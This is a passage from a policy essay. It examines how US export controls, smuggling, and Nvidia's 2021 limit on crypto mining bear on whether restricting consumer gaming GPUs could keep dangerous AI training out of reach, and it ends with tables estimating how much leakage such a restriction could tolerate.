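The 2022 rule judged a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within that limit, and BIS dropped the limit in 2023. BIS apparently did not think slower connections had made the chips harmless, so slowing the connections on gaming cards might not make them safe either.

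The 2023 rule classifies chips by their total processing performance, their performance density (points per square millimetre), and whether the maker "designed or marketed" them for data centres. Walton, a hardware journalist, says the density test is meant to stop people from building supercomputers out of many weaker chips. The thresholds below are based on a legal summary on Mondaq.

| Performance score | Chip sold for data centres | Chip sold to consumers |
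|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Controlled | Controlled, but an exception is available |
| 2,400 to 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 | Controlled | Not covered |
| 1,600 to 2,400, with a density of at least 3.2 | Controlled | Not covered |

The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, was over the 4,800 limit. *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* (Mui) quotes an Nvidia notice that lists both the card and the H100 as controlled products.

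Notified Advanced Computing, the exception for consumer chips, covers chips that score 4,800 or more but are not meant for data centres, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). An exporter must notify BIS before sending such a chip to China, and BIS can refuse. BIS has less control once the chip is there, because some later transfers within China need no notification under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

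Controls announced in advance also give buyers time to stock up. Companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. A limit on gaming cards announced in advance would have the same problem, and millions of households could stockpile too.

### Why the line is hard to draw

The rule treats two chips with the same score differently if their makers sell them to different customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends keeping this apparent weakness for now. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* argues that a purely technical definition would be very hard to write, because designers would adjust their chips to fall just outside it. IAPS knows of no proposed definition that would prevent this.

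Gaming cards and data-centre GPUs also do much the same work. IAPS interviewed specialists in distributed computing and concluded that, with a lot of engineering, gaming cards could handle large AI jobs at somewhat lower speed. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and five times as fast in 2035. But gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, so they offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. A definition strict enough to exclude every chip useful for AI would therefore exclude good gaming cards too.

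IAPS would eventually like to replace the marketing-based definition with a technical one, and asks manufacturers to make gaming and AI chips easier to tell apart. Manufacturers already have a commercial reason to do so, because a company that can train its models on cheap gaming cards has less need for expensive AI chips. IAPS says Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards in recent years, but warns that the incentive to do this could reverse if gaming cards became the only chips Nvidia could sell in China.

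In the meantime, IAPS recommends that BIS track where gaming cards go, refuse the exception to blacklisted organisations, and refuse it for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. Manufacturers could void warranties and withdraw software updates for cards they suspect are in data centres. Nvidia's software licence already forbids using gaming cards in data centres. These measures would inconvenience a company running thousands of cards but have almost no effect on a person running one at home, which is what the cards are sold for.

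### Reduced cards and smuggled cards

A gaming card scoring just under 4,800 is completely exempt from the rule. To qualify, a version of the RTX 5090 would need a score only a little over a quarter lower than the original's. Nvidia made reduced versions of the card for China. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* describes one, the RTX 5090D V2, which has less memory and lower memory bandwidth than the ordinary card. Memory size and bandwidth matter most for running a model at home, but Chinese AI developers used the card anyway because they could not get Nvidia's better chips.

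The ordinary cards reached China too. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese resellers stockpiling gaming cards and of workshops adding memory to them or reshaping them to better suit data centres. GamersNexus reporters travelled through Asia for *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) and met middlemen, users and repairers who dealt in banned Nvidia GPUs. The repairers salvaged parts from dead boards and modified cards by hand. In the week GamersNexus first published its findings, the US Justice Department had two Chinese nationals arrested in California on suspicion of smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

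No reliable count exists of how many gaming cards got past the controls. IAPS simulated how many a determined Chinese buyer could collect over ten years, and found that the total could reach hundreds of thousands or even millions. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. The larger totals come from a scenario that IAPS considers implausible, because purchases on that scale would provoke tighter controls.

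Controls meant to keep China behind could work even if a buyer built up a large stockpile. IAPS expected such a stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. The buyer could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but could not keep up with the leading American companies. But the same stockpile would defeat controls meant to prevent extinction if reproducing some fixed level of AI were enough to cause it.

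China has since restricted the cards too. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese customs put the RTX 5090D V2 on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, apparently to push companies towards Chinese chips. In the short term, this may just mean higher prices for smugglers. But it shows that an importing government can act against a gaming card when it wants to, and a worldwide agreement would depend on importing governments doing so.

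### The rules in late 2026

American policy has loosened in some ways and tightened in others. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed some exports to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The chip must score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An RTX 5090, at about 6,700 and 1,792 GB/s, is far below both limits. Exporters may also ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers.

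On 19 November 2026, BIS published another rule, about Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule leaves the technical thresholds for chips unchanged, so the 4,800 limit still applies. BIS thinks chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are unusually likely to end up elsewhere, so exporters now also need licences for these countries, with an exception for American companies.

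The new rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that splitting the chips between linked data centres does not avoid the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million points equals about 750 H100s. It also equals about 1,800 RTX 5090s. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s could perform nearly 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the size of the training runs that Scher and colleagues want to ban. The US government can allow this much because it is worried about competition from much larger projects.

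A broader American rule never came into use, so nobody knows how well worldwide licensing would have worked. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, requiring licences for AI chips worldwide and setting quotas by country. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, objected that the rule covered consumer products as well as data-centre ones, however few chips the buyer wanted. SIA (2025) added that it covered older chips already common in gaming, education and agriculture. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but it was right that a rule about AI can easily spread to ordinary goods. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the November 2026 rule formally did so.

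Export controls have begun to affect some American shoppers. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that Micro Center, a chain of computer shops, asks buyers to show identification and declare that they will not export the card. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes a customer who had to do the same to buy a ready-made PC containing the card. The chain is following federal advice on preventing smuggling, but the declaration does not seem to be a legal requirement. These checks show that shops could record who buys powerful cards, but they don't limit how many a person can own or cover cards that are later resold or given away.

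### Nvidia's limit on mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital coins by having computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. GPUs are good at this, and by early 2021 miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia announced that it would limit mining on its next gaming card, the RTX 3060, and sell separate cards to miners (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

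Nvidia's software looked for signs that the RTX 3060 was mining Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine on GPUs, and cut the card's mining speed by about half if it found them. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* notes that the software did not slow the mining of currencies that used different calculations. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman said before the launch that the software, the chip and the card's built-in code checked one another, which would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

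The limit held for about three weeks. The card went on sale on 25 February, and in mid-March Nvidia admitted that it had accidentally released software that removed the limit in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later release restored it. Miners may also have bypassed the limit themselves. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* describes claims of 45 to 50 million guesses a second, but at least one demonstration seems to have involved a currency whose mining Nvidia had never limited.

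The new mining cards Nvidia offered as an alternative were not very attractive either. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the best of them with the RTX 3080, a gaming card. The mining card made 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, while the gaming card made 98 million on 224 watts. Miners therefore had good reason to keep buying gaming cards and to look for ways around any limit on them.

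Limiting AI training would be harder than limiting cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia only had to recognise one well-known calculation, which was the same on every miner's machine. AI training uses the same arithmetic as games, and researchers keep changing their methods. Software might be able to recognise today's usual ways of training a language model, but it would be most likely to miss an unknown method that needed very little hardware.

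Halving a card's speed would also be much less effective against AI than against cryptocurrency mining. A miner who earns half as much may no longer cover the cost of the card, but someone who wants to build a superintelligence can run the card for twice as long. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, they would offset the halving in under eight months. If they cut it by a factor of ten, they would do so in under four.

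A manufacturer might still be able to make a gaming card bad at AI. Nvidia put only limited effort into the mining limit, which was meant to keep cards available for gamers. Removing circuits or connections from the chip, as some proposals for consumer hardware suggest, would be harder to reverse than a software limit. But the mining limit is a poor precedent for protecting humanity with software on millions of machines that their owners control, since one mistake by Nvidia undid it.

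### How much leakage each danger could tolerate

Neither control was as strict as a serious attempt to prevent extinction would be. The export rule left people in the United States and many other countries free to buy gaming cards, so a smuggler could buy them legally and carry them across a border. Smuggling would be harder if every major government enforced the same limit, so the cards that reached China don't show that a worldwide restriction would fail.

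In other respects, the two controls were easier to make work. They applied only to new sales, not to cards people already owned, and they were useful even if they only reduced the number of cards going to miners. If a third of new cards still went to miners, gamers would get the other two thirds. But a restriction meant to prevent extinction has to keep everyone who would build a dangerous AI from having enough cards to do it.

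Suppose a restriction covers a million gaming cards. The table shows what percentage of them would have to escape the restriction for somebody to have enough cards to do each job in a year. The card numbers come from the earlier estimates of training and human learning, and assume no losses from slow connections. None of these jobs is known to be enough to end humanity.

| Job | RTX 5090s needed | Tolerable leakage if one group gets every escaped card | Tolerable leakage if 100 groups share them equally |
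|---|---|---|---|
| A leading training run of 2025 | 200,000 | Under 20% | Any amount |
| Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1,500 | Under 0.15% | Under 15% |
| A human lifetime of learning, on Forethought's estimate | 380 | Under 0.038% | Under 3.8% |
| Growing up to be an engineer, on Byrnes's estimate | 24 | Under 0.0024% | Under 0.24% |
| Anything that needs one card | 1 | None | None |

Police and customs officers could make a real difference in the middle rows by breaking up large purchases, even if they missed most small ones. This would not help in the last row, because each of the 100 groups would already have enough. The last row includes the misuse of a published model that fits on one card. Every suitable card bought before the restriction would count as leakage from the first day.

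The export controls give some idea of how much leakage to expect from a determined buyer. IAPS estimates that even with better enforcement, a Chinese stockpiler could get about a third of the cards it otherwise would. A worldwide restriction that leaked a third of its cards to one group would fail in every row of the table. Hobbyists have far less money and organisation than a state, so they are better described by the last column, where the same leakage would still be too much to stop any job except the leading training run.

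Leaked cards also accumulate while the number needed falls. Suppose 0.01% of the million cards leaked each year, all to one group. That group would take almost four years to collect 380. But if better methods cut the number needed by two-thirds each year, it would have enough in a little over a year.
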